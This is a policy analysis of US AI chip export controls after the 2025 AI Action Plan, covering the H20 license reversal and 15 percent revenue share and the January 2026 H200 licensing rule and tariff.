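# US chip export controls since July 2025, measured against the AI Action Plan's enforcement goals

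## What the 2025 plan asked for and how chip export controls work

The United States limits the sale of advanced AI chips to China through export controls, which require a seller to get a government license before certain goods leave the country or pass from one foreign buyer to another. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules, decides on license applications and pursues violators. On July 23, 2025, the Trump White House released a national AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which called for stronger enforcement of the chip controls and new controls on chipmaking equipment. This report examines whether the government then did what the plan said about chip exports.

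The AI Action Plan's introduction describes "policy recommendations" and goals for "near-term execution by the Federal government", but the plan is not a law. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US Administration Rolls Out 'America's AI Action Plan'* (2025), counted more than 90 federal actions in it and called it "largely not self-executing", meaning that agencies have to act on it and Congress may have to pass laws or provide funding for some items. Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. The commerce secretary did not sign, although the Commerce Department leads most of the chip recommendations.

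None of those recommendations has a deadline. The closest thing to a timetable is a remark by Kratsios. *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, by the law firm Akin, reports that he expected agencies to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months. That would have meant July 2026 at the latest.

### The plan's passages on chips

The chip passages are in the last of the plan's three parts, which covers diplomacy and security. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the full text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

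Under the heading "Strengthen AI Compute Export Control Enforcement", the White House says that advanced computing power brings "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities", so keeping it from adversaries is a matter of national security. One of the section's two recommendations concerns location verification, meaning any method of confirming which country a chip is in after its sale. Commerce, the White House science office (OSTP) and the National Security Council (NSC) are to work with industry and "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to "ensure that the chips are not in countries of concern". Because the agencies only have to "explore" these features, they could satisfy the recommendation by holding a few meetings with chipmakers and then dropping the idea.

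The other recommendation is to "establish a new effort" in which Commerce works with the intelligence agencies on chip enforcement worldwide. This part is firm, since such an effort either exists or does not, though it may leave little public trace. The details are less firm. The effort "would include" watching technical developments to find the countries through which smugglers divert chips. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a user, use or country that the government did not authorize. The findings "could then be used to expand and increase end-use monitoring" where the risk of diversion is high, especially in countries where BIS has no export control officer. End-use monitoring consists largely of visits by US officials to confirm that a chip is where the exporter said it would be. The plan presents more of these visits only as a possibility, though many readers would consider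 them central to enforcement.

The plan makes one recommendation under its next heading, "Plug Loopholes in Existing Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls". It asks Commerce to "develop new export controls on semiconductor manufacturing sub-systems". These are the major parts of a chipmaking machine, such as light sources, vacuum systems and gas delivery units, that a supplier can sell separately. The White House's reason is that the United States and its allies control the big machines but leave many of the parts uncontrolled, so a Chinese firm that cannot buy a machine may still be able to buy much of what goes into it.

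This recommendation is the easiest to check because it has one responsible agency, a definite action and a product that would appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Commerce could also carry it out alone. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule, invite comments and wait before it takes effect. BIS has used this exemption for chip rules, including those of January and November 2026, which both took effect on the day they were published. The recommendation doesn't list any subsystems, so on a generous reading, a rule on a single component would satisfy it.

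Under "Align Protection Measures Globally", the White House wants allies to adopt US controls and "not backfill", that is, not sell China products that American companies are barred from selling there. It threatens allies who do backfill with secondary tariffs and the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to foreign-made goods produced with US technology. Most of the four recommendations that follow call for planning and coordination.

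| Recommendation | Who leads | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification on AI chips | Commerce, OSTP and NSC, with industry | "explore" |
| Chip enforcement effort with intelligence agencies | Commerce | "establish" |
| More end-use monitoring where diversion risk is high | Commerce, through the same effort | "could then be used to expand" |
| Controls on chipmaking subsystems | Commerce | "develop" |
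| Technology protection measures that complement one another | Commerce and State | "develop, implement, and share information" |
| Diplomatic plan to bring allies' controls into line | State | "develop" (a plan) |
| Controls agreed among smaller groups of countries | No agency named | "expand" (initiatives) |
| Adoption of US controls by allies | Commerce and Defense | "coordinate" |

Another reason the alignment items are hard to score is that their success depends on foreign governments. The State Department can write a strategic plan without changing Dutch or Japanese policy.

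### How a chip control works

The rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS issues and amends. An exporter begins by classifying the product. The EAR contain a long list of controlled goods, and the entry for AI chips has the number 3A090. What brings a chip under it is performance, which BIS expresses as total processing performance (TPP), a figure that combines the chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The formula stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprints the whole entry:

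$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

The exporter adds up the result over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third) per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because the industry conventionally counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so the chip's data sheet normally lists 2 × MacTOPS.

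Take the H200, the strongest chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation and the one at the center of the dispute over sales to China. For the standard version, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That number assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. BIS counts only dense calculation, where it skips nothing, and this halves the speed to 1,979. Multiply by 8 bits and the TPP is 15,832. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, and the product comes out the same. (For chips where it does not, BIS takes the highest value.)

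The main threshold in the entry is a TPP of 4,800, which the H200 exceeds more than three times over. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a second threshold of 21,000 for chips that it might license to China, and its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives the H200 as an example of a chip below it. The H200 is below that threshold only if dense operations are counted, since with sparsity it would score 31,664. The dense score also fits a US import tariff, which has two bands, one of them running from a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500, according to a copy of the text that the trade-services firm Gomsa (2026) posted.

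The strictest paragraph of the entry, 3A090.a, also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic dies (counting only those made with modern, non-planar transistors). Without this second test, a designer could split one large processor into several small ones, each under 4,800, and let the buyer join them up again. A less strict paragraph, 3A090.b, covers some weaker or less dense chips. The entry does not cover chips below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centers, so much gaming hardware is exempt.

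Exporters classify their own products, so the system depends on honest data sheets. But under a January 2025 rule, when a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) exports an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that it is a 3A090.a data-center chip unless the foundry shows otherwise. The foundry can do so with a data sheet from a BIS-approved designer or, in some cases, with proof that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

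Once a chip has been classified, whether its export needs a license depends on the destination and the user. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), controlled AI chips have needed a license since November 19, 2026 for export to countries in three of the EAR's country groups, and to five other countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion. The most important group is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. A chip also needs a license, wherever it is going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. Exporting to a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Ireland therefore requires a license, just as exporting to its parent in Beijing does.

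The headquarters test dates from November 2023. In January 2025, BIS moved it to another part of the EAR through a broader rule. Four months later, before companies had to comply with that rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. This left even people whose job is to follow the rules unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. When asked, BIS said that it did, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

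A license requirement obliges the exporter to apply for permission to ship, but it is not a ban. The August 2026 text of the EAR, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires applicants for the strongest AI chips to submit a purchase order and state the total TPP of what they want to ship. BIS generally limits the license to the quantity on the order. BIS and other agencies judge the application under a review policy set out in the regulations. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its merits.

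The choice between these policies affects whether companies apply for a license at all. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, on certain conditions. It estimated that the change would bring in 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when denial isn't presumed. The H200's classification didn't change, and exporters still needed a license. BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies' facilities outside China, so the same firm could face a more lenient review for an H200 sent to Shanghai than for one sent to Kuala Lumpur.

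Enforcement begins after a chip has shipped, whether or not the exporter sought a license. BIS can inspect, impose fines, and add foreign companies to its Entity List. Exports to anyone on the list need a license, which BIS usually refuses. GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes investigating and enforcing violations as Commerce's exclusive responsibility, though federal prosecutors take the criminal cases to court. Unlike license officers, who review applications brought to them, enforcement officers have to find the people who never applied.

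### The controls before July 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China on October 7, 2022. The chip controls considered both how fast a chip could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia soon sold China versions with slower links. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to those versions by rewriting the chip entry in its current, simpler form. It also specified which other goods BIS controls because they contain such chips. By early 2025 the entry also covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries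 into tiers and controlled the weights of some AI models. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's update to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS didn't formally rescind the rule until *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in November 2026, so for 18 months the published regulations contained license requirements that nobody enforced. The AI Action Plan came out during that period, in July 2025, the same month the Trump administration reversed its own stop on sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip to China.

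### Strictness, licensing and enforcement

People who argue over whether Washington is "tough" on chips often mean different things by the word. Some mean how strict the rules are, including which chips, destinations and users need a license and which policy BIS applies when it reviews applications. Others mean how many licenses BIS grants and for how many chips. Still others mean enforcement, which covers how likely smugglers are to be caught and what happens to those who are.

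The strictness of the rules, licensing decisions and enforcement can move in opposite directions. BIS can leave every threshold unchanged and approve every application. It can loosen a review policy and then leave applications undecided for months. It can also extend the license requirement to a new country without posting any inspectors there, which makes the rules stricter but leaves smuggling about as easy as before. A change of review policy, such as that of January 2026, is a borderline case. This report treats it as a change in strictness because it alters the text of the rules but doesn't determine what BIS then grants.

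The quality of the evidence also varies. The regulations are public, but individual license decisions are mostly confidential, so the public learns about them through company statements, testimony and leaks. Fines, blacklistings and indictments provide evidence of enforcement, but they are hard to interpret because a rise in prosecutions may reflect better detection or more smuggling. They also leave out smuggled chips that nobody caught.

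The plan's recommendations on location verification, work with the intelligence agencies and extra end-use monitoring all concern enforcement. The subsystem recommendation would make American rules stricter, and the alignment passage aims to do the same for allies' rules. The plan makes no recommendations on licensing. It sets no performance limit for China, names no chip and gives BIS no guidance on which applications to approve. Its passages on enforcement and chipmaking refer to "foreign adversaries" and "countries of concern" without naming China.

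### Whether licensed sales contradict the plan

This silence is why two informed people can read the same pages and disagree about whether selling the H200 to China went against them.

Those who see a contradiction can point to the White House's stated reason for its enforcement recommendations, "denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource", meaning advanced AI compute. A chip with more than three times the threshold performance is advanced by BIS's own measure. Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published the same week as the plan, describes the goal the same way, as denying countries of concern access to the most advanced chips. On this view, it makes little sense to hunt for smuggled chips while licensing the same model for sale to the same country, because better enforcement would only determine who supplies China.

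Defenders of licensed H200 sales to China can argue that the plan's recommended actions are aimed at diversion, which does not include sales the government has authorized. The phrase "the most advanced chips", from Crowell & Moring's paraphrase of the plan, also does not obviously cover the H200, which by 2026 was a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. Defenders can add that the plan is largely about promoting sales. Under the heading "Export American AI to Allies and Partners", the White House urged exports of the whole range of American AI technology, including hardware, and called a failure to meet foreign demand "an unforced error" that would send buyers to America's rivals. CNAS (2025), a Washington national security think tank, saw this turn from restricting American AI abroad to promoting it as the real break with the Biden years. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)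 announced the January rule, its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, similarly argued that selling the H200 to China "under controlled conditions" would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The plan's text gives little support to that last step. The export passage covers "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and the concern it states is that allies will come to depend on Chinese technology. Selling to China to keep its developers on American chips is a different argument, whatever its merits, and the White House did not make it in the plan. The same part of the plan opens with a call to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". A stronger point for the defense is that none of the recommendations deals with licenses, so no agency broke one by approving sales, although those sales are hard to reconcile with the reason the White House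 gave for enforcement.

Location verification is simplest when a whole class of chips is banned from a country, because any such chip found there is a violation. Once BIS has licensed some H200s for China, an H200 in Shenzhen may be legal, so an inspector also has to know which chip it is, who bought it and under which license.

### How to judge each recommendation

Each recommendation receives one of four verdicts, based on its status as of December 6, 2026. A recommendation counts as carried out if the responsible agency did what the recommendation's verb required and a public record shows it, such as a rule, a program or a specific official statement. It counts as partly carried out if the government did a recognizable share of the work, for instance by controlling a few subsystems but not the rest. A company's actions count only if officials asked for them.

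"Not carried out" means that there is no public sign of action. This verdict can be close to certain for subsystem controls, because a control does not bind exporters until BIS announces it. It is tentative for the work with intelligence agencies, which could be happening in secret.

"Overridden" applies where the administration made a decision that defeats the purpose of a recommendation or of the reason behind it. An agency that shelves a recommended rule as part of a trade deal with China has overridden the recommendation, while an agency that never gets around to writing the rule has not carried it out. Only "overridden" can apply to licensed chip sales, and only when they are measured against the plan's stated aim of denial, because the plan made no recommendation on licensing.

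The verb in each of the plan's recommendations determines what counts as meeting it. The plan says only to "explore" location verification, so Commerce could fully meet that goal without any chip reporting its location. An assessment therefore needs to cover both whether the wording was satisfied and whether the US came closer to keeping chips out of countries of concern, which is what the White House wanted.

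## H20 sales to China and the 15 percent revenue share

Nvidia built the H20 so that it could sell an AI chip in China without a license. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring one anyway. In July it promised to grant licenses. About a week later, the White House called in its AI Action Plan for denying adversaries advanced computing power, even though the promised licenses would let Nvidia sell some of it to China. In August the administration announced that the government would take 15 percent of the proceeds.

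### A chip designed to fit under the thresholds

The October 2023 controls covered Nvidia's earlier chips for China, and its business there shrank quickly. China had once supplied as much as a quarter of the company's data-center revenue, but Fortune (2024) reported that its share was a mid-single-digit percentage by February 2024. Nvidia developed the H20 as a replacement, and AMD developed the MI308. SiliconANGLE (2025) described both as scaled-down processors that stayed below the controls' performance thresholds.

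The H20 fell just below the control thresholds. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs 296 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368. The less strict paragraph of the chip entry, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6. The H20 falls short of that TPP threshold by just over 1 percent. The paragraph also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density is at least 3.2, but the H20's density is about 2.9, roughly 9 percent too low. The Biden administration accepted this. Gina Raimondo, who then led the Commerce Department, said that US companies "can, will and should" sell China such chips, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

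TPP takes no account of memory, which is where the H20 is strong. Nvidia's specifications for the standard versions of three chips from the same generation show the difference:

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB per second |
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB per second |
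| H200 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second |

Training speed depends mostly on how fast a chip calculates, because the chip processes long stretches of text at once. It takes nearly seven H20s to match the raw computing speed of one H100, not counting the speed lost in linking them together.

During inference, the running of a finished model, the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, or 70 GB, an H20 can read them all about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 has a higher maximum speed for a single user. Its advantage shrinks as the number of users grows, because one reading of the parameters can then serve all of them and calculation speed becomes the limit. Long prompts also favor the H100,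 which calculates faster.

Public Radio East's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025) reports that Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and "an old chip". That description had some merit for training but was misleading for inference, which was the growing part of the market. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in May 2025 that AI work had "transitioned strongly to inference", according to a copy of the call posted by VectorShift. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that Chinese technology companies were already seeking more H20s after the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek. Training and inference also overlap, because developers now train models partly by having them generate many attempts at a problem, which is itself inference.

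### The license requirement and its reversal

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. BIS did not publish a rule. The EAR allow it to tell a single company that a particular product needs a license because of how a buyer might use it. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. BIS's formula had left out both measures. Nvidia also said that officials feared the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

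Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion, according to Nvidia (2025). It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for components it had promised to buy. Its gross margin fell to 60.5 percent from 78.4 percent a year earlier, which Nvidia attributed mainly to the charge and partly to the launch of more complex systems. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 orders the next quarter.

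Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied hard against the license requirement. In mid-July Nvidia and AMD said that Washington would let them resume sales of the H20 and MI308, as the Associated Press (2025) reported. The license requirement stayed in place, although headlines called this the end of a ban. The government had only given an assurance about how it would decide applications. Officials began reviewing applications in late July, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), at about the time the AI Action Plan came out.

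### The arguments for selling the H20

The administration mainly argued that if Chinese developers kept using American chips, they would keep building on American technology. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving that work to another company's chips takes time and money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia made the case more gently, telling Fortune (2025) that America "cannot repeat 5G", the mobile technology in which Huawei of China became a leading supplier.

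Huawei was also the alternative supplier that defenders of the sales had in mind. Outside analysts estimated that its Ascend 910C could perform about 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, more than five times the H20's speed, with a somewhat lower memory bandwidth of 3.2 TB per second. On those figures, Huawei could design a substitute for the H20, but it could not make enough of them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the April requirement, which amounts to between 300,000 and 400,000 chips at the reported prices of $12,000 to $15,000 each. As long as Huawei could not meet demand, H20s would mostly have added to China's computing power rather than displaced Huawei's chips. That weakens the short-run argument for selling, though it is little guide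 to which software Chinese developers will use in ten years.

Trade talks were another motive. Lutnick connected the resumption to an agreement on rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 as a negotiating chip. This may have been a good trade, but a supply of magnets did nothing to reduce the risk that officials gave as their reason for the license requirement in April, which was that H20s would go into a Chinese supercomputer.

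### What the government announced and what it collected

Trump confirmed the revenue share at a news conference on August 11, 2025. He said he had told Huang to "pay us as a country something" in exchange for "a release", and that Huang had bargained him down from 20 percent to 15. Ruwitch (2025) reported that Trump also suggested he might allow a weakened version of the newer Blackwell chip for a cut of 30 to 50 percent. Fortune (2025) reported that Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies.

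Very little of this was put in writing. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the payment was not a condition of the licenses. On August 27 Kress said that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales* quotes her telling Bloomberg that she had her licenses and would not pay until she saw "a true regulatory document". On September 26 Nvidia still cited the lack of a regulation when Export Compliance Daily (2025) asked about the licenses.

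Nvidia never paid the 15 percent share. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators under oath on December 2, 2026, that he had rejected the idea because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". Of the few H20s the company did ship, he said, "we didn't pay any 15 percent", as Gooding (2026) reports in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the president's account of a concluded deal. Perhaps Huang agreed to a number and Nvidia's lawyers then waited for a legal instrument that was never issued.

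Teter could speak only for Nvidia. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that the company was ready to pay the 15 percent. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China for that quarter, but it is unclear whether it paid any share of that revenue.

### The law on export fees and export taxes

The most direct obstacle is the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that gives BIS its powers. Under it, "no fee may be charged in connection with" the filing, handling or review of a license application. No court seems to have interpreted the phrase, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The government could argue that the revenue share isn't such a fee because it falls due when a chip is sold, after BIS has decided the application. But Trump described the payment as being in exchange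 for a "release", which makes that argument difficult.

A lawyer defending the payment might also argue that 15 percent of sales is too large and open-ended to count as a "fee", but it might then be a tax, and the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong 2026) relies on a Supreme Court decision about cable television distinguishing charges that cover the cost of a service from charges that raise revenue. Reviewing a license application costs BIS about the same whether the chips sell for $1 million or $1 billion. Erik Jensen, a tax scholar at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that he could not see what the payment could be except a tax.

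Even Congress could not have authorized some versions of the arrangement, because the Constitution's Export Clause forbids any tax or duty on goods "exported from any State". The Supreme Court has read the clause broadly, striking down taxes on the shipping documents and marine insurance of exported goods, though it allowed a general income tax that an exporter had to pay. In 1998 it also rejected a charge on cargo leaving American ports that Congress had called a user fee. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* quotes the Court's reason, which was that the charge "bears the indicia of a tax". The charge depended on the value of the cargo, just as Nvidia's payment would have depended on the value of its sales.

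But H20s are made in Taiwan and can go to China without passing through the United States. CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* points out that US export controls cover such chips even though they are not exported from any American state. Dong, who argues that the whole scheme is illegal, concedes that some cases support this narrower reading of the Export Clause and that the Supreme Court has not settled the question. Much of the early criticism cited the clause, but it is therefore a weaker argument against the H20 payment than the ban on license fees, which applies wherever the chips are made.

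The administration offered no detailed legal defense of the revenue share. The day after Trump's announcement, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics. In January 2026, the administration collected its share of H200 sales through a 25 percent import tariff, under a law that allows the president to impose duties. The change of method suggests that officials saw that demanding 15 percent without such a law was legally weak.

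A lawsuit would also have needed a plaintiff with standing, someone the payment had harmed and a court could help. Nvidia and AMD were the obvious candidates but had little reason to sue. Peter Harrell, a former Biden White House official, told NPR (2025) that it was hard to imagine them challenging a deal they had just accepted. The Congressional Research Service adds that a company could win a challenge to the charge and then lose its license.

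Dong proposes many other possible plaintiffs, including rival chip sellers, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, American buyers who face shortages, and states that tax Nvidia's profits. Most would argue that the government would not have granted the licenses without the payment, so the payment caused their losses. But a judge might strike down the payment and leave the licenses in place, which would not help a rival chip seller. States have a simpler claim, since a payment to the federal government would reduce Nvidia's taxable profit, but Nvidia made no such payment on the H20. Two shareholders sued Nvidia in Delaware in January 2026, after the H200 deal, but they asked for company records and did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement.

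Some critics objected to the charge on policy grounds. The Progressive Policy Institute argued that decisions about sensitive exports should rest on security analysis alone, and that revenue would distort them. According to TBPN Digest's *Former Biden White House official Peter Harrell* (2025), Harrell also worried that revenue would distort decisions at the Commerce Department. He added that the charge weakened the case for selling the chips, because it would make American chips more expensive than Huawei's. Nvidia would have had to raise prices by almost 18 percent to keep its income per chip unchanged after giving up 15 percent. It ended up paying nothing, so the charge was not the reason so few H20s were sold.

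### Beijing's response and the sales that followed

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025, about two weeks after the American reversal, to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Citing unnamed American AI experts, the regulator said Nvidia had developed technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia replied that its chips had no "backdoors" that would let anyone control them remotely. The regulator offered no public proof, but its suspicion had some basis. American lawmakers had proposed mandatory location tracking for exported chips, and the AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location verification a week before the summons.

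Beijing then urged local companies not to use the H20, according to Capital Brief (2025). The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended Chinese leaders. China also had a clear industrial interest in sending orders to Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much each motive mattered.

By late August a few of Nvidia's Chinese customers had licenses, but the company had shipped nothing under them. Kress said that H20 shipments could reach $2 billion to $5 billion in the next quarter if political problems eased, but they did not. Through late October, the licenses had produced about $50 million in revenue, according to the Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's quarterly filing. That is about 1 percent of what Nvidia had sold in the weeks before the April requirement, and the government's share would have been $7.5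 million. Nvidia had earned about $650 million from selling H20s to a single unrestricted customer outside China. Teter's remark in December 2026 that the company's shipments under the arrangement were "not very much" suggests that sales never recovered.

### The H20 decision against the plan

The H20 decision broke none of the plan's recommendations, which don't cover licenses or charging for them. It did contradict the aim of denying adversaries advanced AI compute, though less severely than the later H200 sales. The White House may not have counted the H20 as "advanced", since the chip fell below every threshold in the chip entry and the plan was published just after the White House had promised to license it. But the same administration had judged the chip dangerous enough to restrict three months earlier, and its memory bandwidth had not changed since. "Overridden" would be too strong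 a verdict, because the decision came before the plan and sent so few of Nvidia's chips to China, in large part because of Beijing.

The arrangement made two other parts of the plan harder to carry out. The White House wanted allies to give up sales to China for the sake of shared security. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, warned that allies would conclude the principles were negotiable if the United States put a price on its concerns. There is no public evidence that an ally refused a request on those grounds. The conflict with location verification was more concrete, because the government was asking chipmakers to consider features that would reveal where a chip was while one of them was trying to persuade Chinese regulators that its products had no such features.

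## The January 2026 rule and tariff for H200 sales to China

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. He wrote that he had told President Xi Jinping, who "responded positively", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump OKs sale of Nvidia AI chips to China* (2025). The German broadcaster DW reported that sales would be limited to "approved customers" and that 25 percent would go to the United States. The trade publication eeNews Europe reported that similar terms could apply to AMD and Intel, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin generations would stay restricted.

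Trump's post left open what the 25 percent was a percentage of and which law would require anyone to pay it. The H20 payment had failed because it had no legal instrument behind it, but this time the government produced two within six weeks. BIS issued a licensing rule on January 13, 2026, Trump signed a tariff proclamation the next day, and both took effect on January 15. Together they do what the post promised, although the rule doesn't mention a payment and the proclamation doesn't mention China.

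### Which chips and shipments qualify

The Bureau of Industry and Security set two limits for the chips it would consider licensing to China. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) must be below 21,000, and its total memory bandwidth, the H20's strong point, must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth figure includes traffic between the processor and memory chips both in the same package and elsewhere on the board. Applicants must also report how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, but the rule does not limit that speed.

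The manufacturers' specifications show where the limits fall. The tariff uses the same two measures but covers narrower ranges.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Within BIS's limits for China | Within the tariff's ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

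AMD's chip falls below the TPP limit by less than half a percent, so BIS probably set the limit to fit that chip. According to the rule's summary, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The amended regulation doesn't repeat that requirement, though its cap on volume has a similar effect.

For chips within the limits, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review if the applicant supplies a set of certifications. Some lawyers had described the old policy as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service. The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The law firm WSGR reads "China" as including Hong Kong. The presumption of denial still applies to other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia.

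BIS still presumes denial for H200 shipments to China that start outside the United States. This includes shipments straight from Taiwan, where the chip is made, which would be the most direct route but which BIS treats as reexports. The same policy applies to transfers within China, so a licensed buyer in Shanghai would need a new license to pass its chips to another Chinese company, and would probably not get one.

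BIS gave no specific reason for keeping the stricter policy on shipments from abroad. It probably did so because the rest of the arrangement depends on the chips passing through the United States. Chips shipped directly from Taipei to Shanghai would bypass both the required US laboratory test and the US import duty.

### Conditions on supply and volume

The applicant, usually the chipmaker, is responsible for all the certifications. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements", by any method it thinks appropriate, and a false statement to BIS violates the export regulations. An applicant can also receive case-by-case review by promising to submit the certification before the chips leave. BIS estimated that 100 extra applications a year would add 28.3 hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes each. That would barely be enough time for the first condition, though agencies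 often produce such figures by formula.

Under that condition, the exporter must certify, with supporting data, that sales to China will not delay any US customer's existing or new order for any of its advanced chips. It must also certify that the sales will not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for US users. BIS could check both claims against the exporter's order book, its delivery times and its agreements with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips.

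CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) argues that no exporter could credibly make this promise. The H200 uses the same TSMC production process and advanced packaging as Blackwell, and TSMC's chief executive had said advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. High-bandwidth memory was also scarce. SK Hynix, with roughly 60 percent of the market, had sold its entire output through 2026, and Micron could supply only half to two-thirds of what its core customers wanted. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that analysts also fear the United States would lose more computing power than China gained if H200s displaced better chips for American buyers.

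An exporter could most easily meet the condition with H200s it had already made. For new production, much would depend on the rule's allowance for "normal lead times". In its report for the quarter that ended in April 2026, Nvidia said that its manufacturing lead times had sometimes exceeded 12 months. If a year's wait is normal, BIS would struggle to show that a Chinese order had caused a delay. The condition also protects only customers in the United States, so Nvidia could meet it while delaying a Japanese or British order to fill a Chinese one.

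The volume cap is more precise. The exporter must give BIS evidence that the total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau will be no more than 50 percent of the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The count of US shipments runs from the product's launch to the date of the application. The rule's introduction expresses the cap in units instead, but for a single model the result is the same, because every chip has the same TPP and it cancels out:

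$$N_{\text{China}} \times 15{,}832 \le 0.5 \times N_{\text{US}} \times 15{,}832 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N_{\text{China}} \le 0.5 \times N_{\text{US}}$$

Because the cap depends on all past US sales, it is generous for a chip like the H200, which had sold well but was becoming outdated. A chip designed only for China, like the H20, would have a cap of zero.

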